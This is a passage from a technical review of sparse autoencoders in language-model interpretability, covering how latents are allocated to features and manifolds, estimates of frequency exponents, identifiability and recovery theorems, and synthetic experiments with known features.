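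The result can be checked by hand by setting two gains equal. Another latent on the manifold lowers the loss by $p_1 \beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, and a latent for the next ordinary feature lowers it by $p_1 D^{-1.5}$. The table gives the results for $\beta = 0.05$. Its figures are calculated from the model's equations and do not appear in the paper.

| Latents | Features found | Features per 100 latents |
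|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 540 | 54 |
| 1 million | 108,000 | 11 |
| 100 million | 2.9 million | 3 |

The shortfall grows with the size of the SAE, so extrapolating from a small SAE overestimates how many features a large one will recover. A designer who found one feature for every two latents in a small SAE would expect about 50 million features from the large one.

### How slowly the gains decline

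Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs behave like this, because they know neither the true feature frequencies nor the geometry of real manifolds. They present the paper mainly as a way of framing the problem. Their experiments on artificial manifolds still give some idea of $\beta$, which depends heavily on one detail of the geometry.

On hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, tiling continued as many more latents were added. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents, so ten times as many latents lowered the loss by about 11 per cent. The loss on the higher-dimensional spheres was still falling at 10,000 latents.

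When the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off once the SAE had roughly twice as many latents as the manifold has dimensions. The SAE had probably learned a set of axes, with one latent for the positive side of each axis and one for the negative. JumpReLU SAEs levelled off at about the same number. In the model, this corresponds to a very large $\beta$, so such a manifold uses only a handful of latents, and the rest are available for other features.

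A likely reason is that a latent fires when the input's component along its encoder direction exceeds a fixed threshold. To fire on a point at distance 0.5, the latent needs a threshold below 0.5. At distance 2, the same latent fires on everything within about 75 degrees of its direction, which is far too wide for a tile. A threshold high enough to make the latent narrow for strong inputs would make it miss the weak ones.

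Distance from the centre corresponds to a feature's intensity, and Michaud and colleagues consider varying intensity more realistic. They call this variation probably the strongest argument against the worry about manifolds. But they note that a low-dimensional manifold may "ripple" through many other dimensions, and they have not tested how SAEs handle that. Curvature in real layers may also matter, since *The Geometric Wall* (2026) attributes differences in reconstruction error between layers to it.

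### How fast feature frequencies fall

To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. They ranked the latents by how often they fire and measured the slope of firing frequency against rank, on logarithmic scales, between the 100th and the 10,000th latent. The slope was −0.74 in an SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one with about 32,000. If each latent matched one feature, they write, these slopes would imply an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7.

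That does not follow from the paper's own definition. If frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the same measurements give $\alpha$ between −0.43 and −0.26. The paper's second version still has the figures 0.5 to 0.7.

Without the correction, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 would put SAEs in the bad regime whenever $\beta$ is lower than that, as it is on hollow spheres. The corrected $\alpha$ is negative, and therefore below any positive $\beta$, so the number of features found would keep pace with the width. But a negative $\alpha$ cannot describe all features. If frequencies kept falling that slowly, their sum would grow without limit, which would mean an unlimited number of active features on each token. The model's power law for the loss also requires a positive $\alpha$. The curve must therefore become steeper somewhere beyond the measured range.

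Other SAEs have steeper curves. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured slopes between −1.00 and −1.20 in the middle of the range for three TopK SAEs on an early layer of Gemma-2-2B, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.2. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a Zipf curve to SAEs of the size used for GPT-2 small and found an exponent of about 1.0, or an $\alpha$ near 0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also use a Zipf-like distribution as the default for their artificial features, but they assume it based on concept frequencies in natural data.

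Michaud and colleagues offer another estimate of $\alpha$, which they call highly speculative. If language models improve with size by learning ever rarer features, the exponent of that improvement should equal $\alpha$. Published values of this exponent are 0.07 and 0.34.

The last column of the table, also calculated from the model, shows what each estimate would mean if $\beta$ were 0.05, as on the hollow spheres.

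| Basis of the estimate | Implied $\alpha$ | Extra features from 100 times the width |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, as Michaud and colleagues read it | 0.5 to 0.7 | 25 to 17 times |
| Gemma Scope, by their definition of $\alpha$ | −0.43 to −0.26 | 100 times |
| TopK SAEs, Peter and Søgaard | 0 to 0.2 | 100 to 56 times |
| GPT-2-sized SAEs, Ayonrinde | about 0 | 100 times |
| Improvement of language models with size | 0.07 to 0.34 | 92 to 37 times |

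Even with slow gains from tiling, most of these estimates imply a moderate shortfall or none. The simulation's dramatic result depends on an $\alpha$ of about 0.5, which the corrected reading of the Gemma Scope curves no longer supports.

All the estimates from SAEs measure how often latents fire, but $\alpha$ describes how often features occur, and tiling would make the two differ. If the latents of a manifold divide its occurrences evenly and without overlap, each fires at a rate of $p_i/n_i$, which in the model is proportional to $p_i^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a feature that occurs 10,000 times as often as another would have latents that fire only about 1.6 times as often. Firing rates could therefore fall slowly even when feature frequencies fall steeply, and the slope measured from SAEs deep in the bad regime might wrongly suggest that they are outside it. The Gemma Scope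 curves are not that flat, as the 100th latent fires 14 to 30 times as often as the 10,000th. This is evidence against the extreme case in which every feature is a finely tiled manifold, but it does not exclude a few large manifolds.

The rare end of the curve matters most for a forecast, since a wider SAE will find its next features there. Peter and Søgaard saw firing rates drop more sharply at that end than a power law would predict, and Ayonrinde found the same beyond roughly the 20,000th latent. This could mean that feature frequencies fall faster there, which would raise $\alpha$. Ayonrinde instead attributes the drop to training, in which rarely firing latents receive few updates, become less useful, and fire even less. If that is right, the drop is only weak evidence about how often the features occur.

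### A test against the frequency threshold

The model also predicts how the threshold changes with $N$, so Templeton and colleagues' rule provides a separate test. The rarest feature found has rank $D$ and therefore a frequency proportional to $D^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is below $\beta$, $D$ grows in proportion to $N$ and the threshold falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is lower, $D$ grows as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ and the threshold falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$. The threshold's exponent therefore depends only on the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which must be close to zero if the threshold is proportional to $1/N$.

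Michaud and colleagues note that their model agrees with Anthropic's finding that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, but do not make this comparison of exponents. The table shows the comparison for an increase from 1 million to 12 million alive latents, the range of Anthropic's three SAEs.

| Exponents | Fall in the threshold | Growth in features found |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ near 0, $\beta$ large | 12-fold | 12-fold |
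| $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta$ large | 42-fold | 12-fold |
| $\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.05$ | 14-fold | 6-fold |

The Anthropic rule corresponds to a 12-fold fall. This is evidence against the middle row, because the rescaled curves would have been out of line by a factor of about 3.5, which should have been visible even in a rough comparison. It doesn't distinguish the top row from the bottom one, because a 12-fold and a 14-fold fall are too close to tell apart with three SAEs and counts based on string searches. In the top row the SAE finds features in proportion to its width, and in the bottom row it finds only half that many.

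So the threshold rule could be correct and still mislead a designer about how many features an SAE contains. The designer could use it to predict which concepts to expect, based on their frequency, but not how many latents merely tile concepts that a smaller SAE already had.

In the model, the reconstruction error falls as $N^{-\alpha}$ or $N^{-\beta}$, whichever has the smaller exponent, so it doesn't show which case applies either. *The Geometric Wall* estimates such an exponent for each layer of a network by fitting the logarithm of the error to the logarithms of width and L0. A low value could mean that features thin out slowly or that the SAE is using its latents for tiling. It could also be an artefact of the fit, which assumes that the error can fall to zero. If some error remains however wide the SAE is, the fitted exponent will be too low.

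### Signs of tiling in trained SAEs

If many latents tiled one low-dimensional manifold, their decoder directions should lie close together. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by measuring the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and its nearest neighbour. The similarities were well above those between random directions, but they found no large group of near-duplicates.

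In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these pairs in one SAE with about 262,000 latents, and none of the neighbours fired over 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents in these pairs fire on single digits or letters. They have no explanation, but wonder whether the SAE began to tile a manifold during training and the sparsity penalty then made one latent in each pair go dead.

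The results were different for Inception-v1, a vision model. In an SAE with 7,680 latents, a sizeable share of the latents had a very close neighbour. These may be duplicates, because an L1 penalty hardly discourages two latents from jointly representing one feature.

Searching for near-duplicate latents works best on manifolds with very few dimensions. On a circle with 24 evenly spaced latents, neighbours have a cosine of 0.97. On a sphere in seven dimensions, a rough packing estimate gives about 0.75 for 1,000 well-spread latents and about 0.9 for 10,000. The search could therefore easily miss a thousand latents on the same sphere, and the slow gains that would cause the most trouble appeared on spheres of about this many dimensions.

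Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give a further reason for caution in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They trained five types of SAE on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and studied manifolds for concepts such as colours, temperature and days of the week. They took the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds and tried to sort the latents back into their groups. They could do this using statistics on which latents fire together, but not using the cosine between decoder directions.

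They also counted how many latents it takes to reconstruct a manifold. The reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, so these SAEs had not learned one compact set of axes. Individual latents covered overlapping stretches of the manifold. In an example from *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, a latent about cold weather fires at one end of the temperature manifold and a latent about extreme heat fires at the other.

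This is evidence of partial tiling in a real language model, and it fits poorly with the tidy solutions that Michaud and colleagues saw when intensity varied. It does not show that $\beta$ is small. Showing that would require following the same manifold across SAEs of very different widths to see whether the number of latents covering it keeps growing, and Bhalla and colleagues report averages over SAEs whose widths differ only by a factor of two. An SAE can also cover a manifold with fewer latents than one per position. For calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit and others for the decade. Twenty such latents could in principle cover a century that would otherwise need a hundred.

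The number of latents a manifold attracts depends on the sparsity setting as well as the manifold's shape. Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on artificial data built from 48 manifolds. A compact set of latents captured the manifolds best when $k$ was near 4. With a lower $k$, the SAE broke them into unrelated pieces, and with a higher $k$, it spread each point over many redundant latents. An estimate of $\beta$ at one sparsity setting may therefore not hold at another.

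### Where the assumptions fail

Superposition contradicts the model's assumption that features are perpendicular. When features overlap, the error on one depends on which others are present, so the loss no longer splits into separate terms for each feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this but keep the assumption for convenience. They also list absorption as a violation of the model's assumptions. Latents that represent a combination of features violate the assumption that each latent represents one feature.

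The model fits TopK SAEs less well than L1 SAEs. An L1 penalty applies to each latent separately, but under TopK a latent for one feature can displace a latent for another from the top k. Most of the measured slopes near −1 come from TopK SAEs.

The model also treats all features as equally strong. Squared error grows with the square of a feature's strength, so an SAE should favour a strong, rare feature over a weak one that is somewhat more common. Peter and Søgaard's results support this. They shrank trained SAEs by keeping only the highest-ranked latents, and reconstruction was better at every size when they ranked latents by average squared activation instead of by how often they fire. The slopes by that measure were −1.03 to −1.27, which would put $\alpha$ between about 0.03 and 0.27. Ranking concepts by their chance of getting a latent would therefore require knowing how strongly the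 network represents each one, which word counts from the training text don't show.

Finally, training does not find the best division of latents. Anthropic's largest SAE had many dead latents, although using even some of them for features it didn't cover would have lowered the loss. Counting only the alive latents corrects $N$, but training may not have divided those as the equations require.

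## Theorems on when features can be recovered

Michaud and colleagues' model assumes that each latent settles on a real feature, and predicts only how many latents each feature gets. Whether latents do settle on real features is a question in dictionary learning, the older mathematical problem of finding unknown directions from many sums of them. Classical theorems state when the data allow only one answer. Newer theorems, written for SAEs, cover dictionaries that are too small, encoders that are too simple, and the behaviour of gradient descent.

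### What makes the answer unique

Suppose every activation vector is $x = Az$. The columns of $A$ are $M$ feature directions in $d$ dimensions, and $z$ lists their strengths, of which at most $K$ are above zero on any input.

With more features than dimensions, recovering the strengths requires sparsity even if $A$ is known, because some combination of feature directions always cancels out. Two lists $z$ and $z'$ give the same activation only if $A(z - z') = 0$. If each list has at most $K$ non-zero entries, their difference has at most $2K$, so the strengths are unique if no combination of $2K$ or fewer directions cancels out. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) calls this the spark condition.

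With noise, a combination that nearly cancels does almost as much harm. The restricted isometry property therefore requires

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Az\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. Checking it means going through every small subset of directions, which is hopeless for a large dictionary. Coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions, is much easier to compute. If it equals $\mu$, any $2K$ directions are independent as long as $(2K-1)\mu < 1$. But this test is very pessimistic. Even at a coherence of 0.15, the average between nearest neighbours in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, it guarantees uniqueness for only three active features. SAEs on language models usually have dozens of active latents.

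When the dictionary $A$ is unknown, the features must also occur in different combinations. Suppose one feature points along (1, 0), another points along (0, 1), and the two always occur together. An alternative dictionary has directions (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89).

| Input | Strengths of A and B | Strengths of C and D |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2, 1 | 2.24, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| (1, 2) | 1, 2 | 0, 2.24 |

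Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, but the wrong one uses fewer latents and has a smaller L1 penalty. If A and B also kept a fixed ratio of strengths, a single latent along their sum could reconstruct both.

If the data also includes the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), where each feature occurs alone, C and D can reproduce them only with a negative strength, which an ordinary SAE does not allow. A wider pair, (0.89, −0.45) and (−0.45, 0.89), can still reproduce every input, but it needs two latents for an input with one feature, so the sparsity requirement rules it out.

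*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) states this need for variety as two assumptions. The first is that no two features always occur together. The second is that the strengths of any set of features that occur together vary freely over some region instead of keeping fixed ratios.

The results above assume that activations are sums of feature directions. Zhou and Klindt derive when this is true for a network trained to classify. If the layer has at least as many dimensions as the labels depend on, the part of its activations that the classifier reads is linear in the underlying variables at the optimum. That part also satisfies the spark condition if the process that generated the labels does. With fewer dimensions, the best network generally distorts the variables nonlinearly. Nobody knows whether language models have enough dimensions, and the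 theorem concerns the layer that feeds the classifier, whereas SAEs are often trained on layers in the middle of the network.

### Uniqueness when the number of features is unknown

The classical results compare dictionaries that have the correct $M$ and $K$, but an SAE's designer knows neither. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) allows both to vary. It postulates that a network's representation is exactly $Az(x)$, where $z$ is non-negative and has at most $K$ non-zero entries, and that $\lVert Av\rVert \ge \gamma\lVert v\rVert$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries. This inequality is the lower half of the restricted isometry property. The paper calls the resulting features atoms.

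Their uniqueness theorem also requires richness, meaning that for every set of $K$ features, the inputs that use only those features produce strengths that do not fit into finitely many lower-dimensional slices. Then no dictionary that meets the same lower bound can reproduce the representation with fewer than $K$ active latents per input. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents needs at least $2K$ active latents on some input. A dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ must be the original, up to order. For example, with a million features and $K = 50$, a dictionary with one fewer latent would need at least 100 active latents on some input.

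The proof starts with a set of $K$ features, whose inputs fill a $K$-dimensional space. A second dictionary covers that space with finitely many subspaces, one for each set of latents. Finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces cannot cover a space, so one set of latents must span all of it, and the second dictionary therefore needs at least $K$ latents per input. If the two dictionaries also have the same size, their sets correspond one to one, and intersecting the subspaces these sets span isolates single features. For example, with $K = 2$, the plane spanned by features A and B meets the plane spanned by A and C only in the line spanned by A.

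To rule out smaller rival dictionaries, Peng and colleagues link each feature to the latents that make it up. They show that if the rival uses fewer than $2K$ latents per input, any group of features is linked to at least as many latents as there are features in the group. By Hall's marriage theorem, each feature can then be paired with a different latent, so the rival has at least as many latents as there are features.

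For almost every choice of directions, they prove a stronger bound. A dictionary of size $M'$, larger than $d$ but smaller than $M$, needs at least

$$1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M}$$

latents on some input. In an embedding with 3,072 dimensions, leaving out a tenth of the latents would therefore require more than 300 active at once.

Richness is a strong assumption. A million features and $K = 50$ give about $10^{235}$ combinations, and each must occur in some input, even contradictory ones such as "entirely in French" with "entirely in Korean". The lower bound on $\lVert Av\rVert$ also excludes rivals with nearly parallel latents. With $\gamma = 0.5$, no two directions may have a cosine above 0.75, so the theorem does not cover an SAE that tiles a manifold finely.

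*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* is more permissive about the unknown number of features. Its definition of identifiability ignores order and scale, and it also allows a feature to be split across several latents. An alternative solution is acceptable if its latents can be grouped, one group per true feature, so that a positive combination of each group points within a small tolerance of that feature. For example, latents at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) count as a split version of a feature along (1, 0), because their sum points along (1, 0). Under this definition, features can be identifiable even though the data do not determine how many latents represent each one.

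### The recovery principle

A real SAE probably has fewer latents than the network has features, and it reconstructs activations imperfectly. Peng and colleagues prove that such a dictionary still recovers the most common features. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the summed frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. For any desired accuracy there is a constant $C$, independent of $m$ and $M$, such that a dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every feature with

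$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

Recovery here covers both direction and firing. As $m$ grows, the tail shrinks and the guarantee extends further down the list of features.

The theorem requires that exactly $K$ features are active on every input and that the SAE uses the same $K$. Whenever one feature is present, any other must be absent with at least some fixed probability. Feature strengths must be spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 without gaps or spikes. The dictionary's loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible for its size.

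Peng and colleagues first show that a small tail means a small error on inputs made of common features. For a set $S$ of $K$ such features, many sets of latents might each reconstruct a patch of the space that $S$ spans, and the number of possible sets grows with $m$. But the lower bound on $\lVert Av\rVert$ forces nearby inputs to have similar latent strengths, so a latent that is strongly active at one point stays active in a small ball around it. They find one such latent, shrink the ball, find another, and repeat until $K$ latents are active throughout the ball. These latents must span almost the same space as $S$, and intersecting such spaces again isolates single features. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final statements and have published versions that a computer can verify.

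The theorem is useless as a numerical forecast. With $K = 32$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the ball shrinks 1,024-fold at each of 32 steps, and the proof requires an error below $10^{-3000}$. The theorem is valuable for the order of recovery it gives, but even that guarantee is weaker than it looks. If frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, as in the allocation model, the number of guaranteed features grows as $m^{\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 0.5$, making an SAE 100 times as wide increases the number of guaranteed features only about 4.6-fold.

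Under Zipf's law, which fits several of the measured firing rates, the theorem guarantees very little. If the network has ten times as many features as the SAE has latents, the tail adds up to 2.3 times the frequency of the most common feature, so the theorem does not guarantee recovery of even that feature unless $C$ is below 0.43. Anthropic's count, by contrast, suggests that the threshold falls in proportion to the number of alive latents. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so it cannot be used to predict that an SAE will miss a feature. Peng and colleagues call the guarantee fairly weak. In simulations they recover far more features than it covers, and on real embeddings many latents of small SAEs reappear in all the larger ones.

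### Parents and children

"Dog" never occurs without "animal", which violates the condition that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. Peng and colleagues prove a version of the recovery principle for families of one parent and two children, where the parent is active whenever a child is and only one child is active at a time. Each family needs three latents, so the tail now starts after the $m/3$ most common families.

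This version guarantees firing but not direction. If feature $j$ is a child of $i$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

Let "animal" point along (1, 0) with strength 2 and "dog" along (0, 1) with strength 1, so an input with both features has activation (2, 1). With $\lambda = 1$, this activation equals "animal" at strength 3 plus the direction (−1, 1). Both latents fire on exactly the right inputs, but the dog latent's direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the true dog direction. A forecast that "dog" will get a latent could therefore pass an F1 test but fail a direction test.

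A negative $\lambda$ would produce absorption, because the parent's strength could then fall to zero when the child is present. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, so any negative $\lambda$ would make the parent's strength negative on some inputs.

Other theorems show that training can favour solutions other than the true features. Shi and colleagues describe a derivation in which absorption lowers the sparsity penalty and leaves the reconstruction unchanged. *C²R* (2026) gives a lemma that L1 and TopK training strictly favour splitting and absorption over the true features at equal reconstruction. It argues that a combined "animal and dog" latent replaces two separate latents, which lowers the total activation or frees a place among the top $k$. These results are compatible with Peng and colleagues' result because the objectives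 differ. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents at its true value, so using fewer does not improve the objective, whereas it does with an L1 penalty or a $k$ that is too small.

Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE recovers. Peng and colleagues only sketch a model of this, in which one, two or three latents represent the features "pet", "dog" and "cat". A single latent fires on all pets. With two latents, the best solution is one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", so neither fires on every pet. With three, a "pet" latent can return alongside the "dog" and "cat" latents. A broad latent that disappears as the SAE gets wider may therefore come back in a still wider one.

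### What a simple encoder can represent

Peng and colleagues' theorems allow the latent strengths to be any sparse function of the input, but a real SAE has to compute them with a single encoder layer. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the best solution for such an encoder, assuming independent features, the same weights in encoder and decoder, no biases and no L1 penalty. When overlapping features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, an optimal SAE's directions match the true ones exactly, but its strengths can still be wrong.

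In one example, the second and third of three features point in opposite directions. Interference again distorts the strengths, so true values of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The strongest feature drops to second place, and the third disappears.

Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. The solution is then unique if the SAE has as many latents as there are features. Language models appear to be far less sparse than this. If a model had 10,000 independent features, each active on one input in 1,000, an average of ten would be active on each input. For at most one to be active on 99.5 per cent of inputs, each feature would have to be active on only about one input in 100,000. Less sparsity would be enough if each feature overlapped with only a few others.

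The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have positive cosine similarity. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy this, so the theorem does not apply to a network with many times more features than dimensions. To improve recovery when features are only moderately sparse, Cui and colleagues give less weight in the loss to activation dimensions that mix many features.

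In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ask which concepts, defined as sets of inputs, an encoder could pick out. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept from all other inputs only if the convex hulls of the two sets do not touch. (A set's convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains it.) Several latents that must all fire together can separate more concepts, because they succeed whenever no other input lies in the concept's own hull or arbitrarily close to it.

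Suppose temperature varies along a straight line in activation space. One latent can pick out "hot". "Mild" lies between cold and hot, so picking it out takes two latents firing together, one that excludes cold and one that excludes hot. No number of latents firing together can pick out "extreme" (hot or cold), because the convex hull of the extreme points contains all the mild ones. If the line bends into an arc, one latent can pick out "mild", and the convex hull of the extreme points no longer contains the mild ones. Whether a concept can have its own latent therefore depends on geometry as well as frequency.

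Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on capacity. If each concept has its own distinct set of at most $c$ latents, an SAE with $m$ latents can represent at most

$$\sum_{j=1}^{c}\binom{m}{j}$$

concepts. With one latent each, 1,000 latents cover 1,000 concepts; with one or two, the limit is 500,500. This puts a ceiling on how many concepts an SAE can represent by combining latents, as with New York City. It guarantees nothing below the ceiling, since many combinations may never occur or may have no meaning. In a TopK SAE, a concept also cannot use more than $k$ latents.

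High precision also requires many latents. For a smooth, rounded concept in $r$ dimensions, the proven error bound scales as the number of latents to the power $-2/(r-1)$. In eight dimensions, halving the bound takes about 11 times as many latents.

### What gradient training finds

A good solution may exist without training ever reaching it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* contains a guarantee for the training process itself, based on what the paper calls neuron resonance. A latent learns a feature reliably when its own firing rate $p$ is close enough to the feature's frequency $f$. If it fires too rarely, it misses occurrences; if it fires too often, it also responds to other features. Apart from logarithmic factors and for large $K$, the workable band is

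$$f \lesssim p \lesssim \min(\sqrt{f},\, d f).$$

If a feature occurs on one input in 10,000 and $d$ is at least 100, the latent may fire on anywhere from one input in 10,000 to one in 100. A latent that fires on one input in 1,000 could match features that occur on anywhere from about one input in a million to one in 1,000. A latent's firing rate therefore only loosely predicts which feature it will learn.

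The upper limit changes from $\sqrt{f}$ to $df$ when the number of features exceeds roughly $d^2$, and the band then narrows as $d$ falls. According to the paper, real networks should be in this regime because they have far more features than dimensions, but they would need more than roughly $d^2$ features. For the Qwen model it studies, which has 1,536 dimensions, that means more than about 2.4 million features.

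The training algorithm, Group Bias Adaptation, has no sparsity penalty. It divides the latents into groups, ten by default, and gives each group a target firing rate. The targets are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, for example from 10 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. Gradient steps adjust the weights to reduce the reconstruction error while the biases stay fixed. About every 50 steps, the algorithm lowers the bias of any latent that has fired more often than its target and raises the bias of any that has hardly fired at all. Other latents keep their biases, so the target works as a ceiling. The designer chooses a spread of firing rates instead of a single $k$ or $\lambda$, but the spread has to include suitable rates. In one artificial test with badly chosen targets, the algorithm found only 3.9 per cent of the features at a cosine of 0.9.

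The proof covers a simpler version with one target rate for all latents. It assumes that feature directions are random and that every input contains the same small number of features, chosen at random and equally strong. All features are therefore equally common, so the proof leaves out the differences in frequency that matter most for a forecast. Under these conditions, if the SAE is wide enough, training recovers every feature with high probability within a constant number of steps.

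The theorem requires the number of latents to be at least the number of features times $p^{-K}$. With 10,000 features, three per input and a firing rate of one in 1,000, that is $10^{13}$ latents. With that many randomly initialised latents, some are likely to start close enough to each feature. The method works with far fewer latents in the paper's experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. On Gemma-2-2B, the full algorithm had the least absorption and the most alive latents of seven SAE types, though other types did better on five of the nine measures. None of these measures compares latents with the model's true features.

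Nelson and colleagues avoid the need for true features by asking whether two training runs give the same result. They show that agreement on the directions is not sufficient. For some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents. To exclude this, they replace restricted isometry with an approximate form that covers only the combinations of latents that actually occur. For a set $S$ of latents with unit-length directions $D_S$, they measure

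$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_S^2)}{|S|} - 1, \qquad G_S = D_S^{\top} D_S .$$

For two latents, this is the square of their cosine. If the approximate property holds, the features vary as described above, and the reconstruction error is low everywhere, then two runs must agree closely on directions and strengths.

The theorem assumes low error, but whether training achieves it depends on the optimiser. With a more powerful encoder that refines its answer in five steps, Nelson and colleagues obtained almost identical dictionaries from different runs on artificial data. On the language model Pythia-160M, the same encoder gave the lowest error of the four SAE types they compared, but its dictionaries agreed less across runs than those of an ordinary TopK SAE. They conclude that optimisation is the main remaining obstacle. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the features are the true ones, because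 C and D from the earlier example could also appear in every run.

### Which conditions one can check before training

Most of these theorems have conditions on features that nobody has found yet.

| Condition | Can one check it on activations before training? |
|---|---|
| Activations are sparse sums of directions | Only in part, by testing whether labelled concepts behave linearly |
| The SAE's $k$ equals the true $K$ | No |
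| Low coherence or restricted isometry | No, as it requires the true directions; Nelson and colleagues' approximate form needs a trained SAE |
| Features sometimes occur apart, in varied strengths | Occurrence, for concepts one can label; strengths, no |
| A feature is more common than the tail | Its own frequency, if one can label it; the tail, no |
| The loss is close to the best possible | No, and not after training either |
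| No positive cosines between features | No, but impossible with more than $2d$ features |
| No other inputs in a concept's convex hull | Yes, on a labelled sample |
| Firing rates and width suit the features | The designer sets both, but suitable values depend on the unknown features |

The convex-hull test is the most practical. A standard linear program can decide from labelled activations whether one flat boundary separates a concept from the rest. The sample has to be large, because a flat boundary in 768 dimensions can produce almost any division of up to 769 points. Passing the test shows only that a suitable latent could exist, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that training would find it.

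Co-occurrence counts are more useful for predicting which features an SAE will not recover. If two concepts never appear apart in the activations an SAE trains on, the reconstruction and sparsity terms do not reward learning them separately, however wide the SAE is. Researchers can find such pairs before training by labelling the text, or add text in which only one of the two concepts occurs.

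## Experiments with known features

Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown features by training an SAE on artificial activation vectors built from features they choose. They pick a set of directions, decide how often and how strongly each one occurs, and add up the active ones to make each vector. They know the number, directions and frequencies of the features before training, so they can test a forecast directly. When no latent matches a feature, the result is also easier to interpret, because the feature is certainly in the data.

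### 256 features in 64 dimensions

In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) carried out an experiment specified in MAIS (Math for AI Safety), a collection of open problems by the mathematician Lionel Levine. Problem MAIS-O43 is about nested pairs of features, a parent and a child, such as "animal" and "dog". MAIS includes a proof that, for a single pair, the dictionary with the lowest loss has one latent for the parent and one for the sum of parent and child, which keeps the L1 penalty low. The open question is how often trained SAEs recover, merge or split the features when there are many pairs.

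The protocol represents 256 features as random directions in 64 dimensions and groups them into 128 pairs. Each feature occurs on one input in 32, with a strength between 1 and 2, so about eight are active at once. Nesting a pair lowers the child's frequency to one input in 1,024. The full grid combines eleven shares of nested pairs, five values of $\lambda$ and three widths (128, 256 and 512), giving 165 settings with 20 random starts each.

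A run counts as a recovery only if every feature has its own latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the two. A latent counts as a merger if it lies within a distance of 0.05 of a combination of two features and has a cosine similarity of at most 0.9 with each.

Plascencia ran ten settings exactly as specified, for 200 runs in total. No run recovered the full dictionary or contained a merger. The numbers of active features and latents in the table follow from the densities in the paper.

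| Nested pairs | $\lambda$ | Width | Active features | Active latents | Median best cosine | Features with a cosine of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01 | 256 | 8.0 | 123 | 0.58 | 0.0 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 256 | 7.2 | 123 | 0.59 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 0.0001 | 256 | 6.1 | 80 | 0.47 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.0003 | 256 | 6.1 | 75 | 0.51 | 9.6 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 256 | 6.1 | 78 | 0.57 | 15.4 |
| 50% | 0.003 | 256 | 6.1 | 115 | 0.73 | 23.1 |
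| 50% | 0.01 | 256 | 6.1 | 122 | 0.58 | 0.0 |
| 80% | 0.01 | 256 | 4.9 | 120 | 0.54 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 256 | 4.1 | 115 | 0.47 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 512 | 6.1 | 120 | 0.71 | 34.3 |

Reconstruction error was at most about 0.1 per cent of the signal, but the SAEs used more active latents than the space has dimensions, so their codes were not sparse in any useful sense. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase. The latents had moved some way towards the features, since 256 random directions would give a median best cosine of only about 0.34. Across all 200 runs, 215 of a possible 51,200 features had a match at 0.95.

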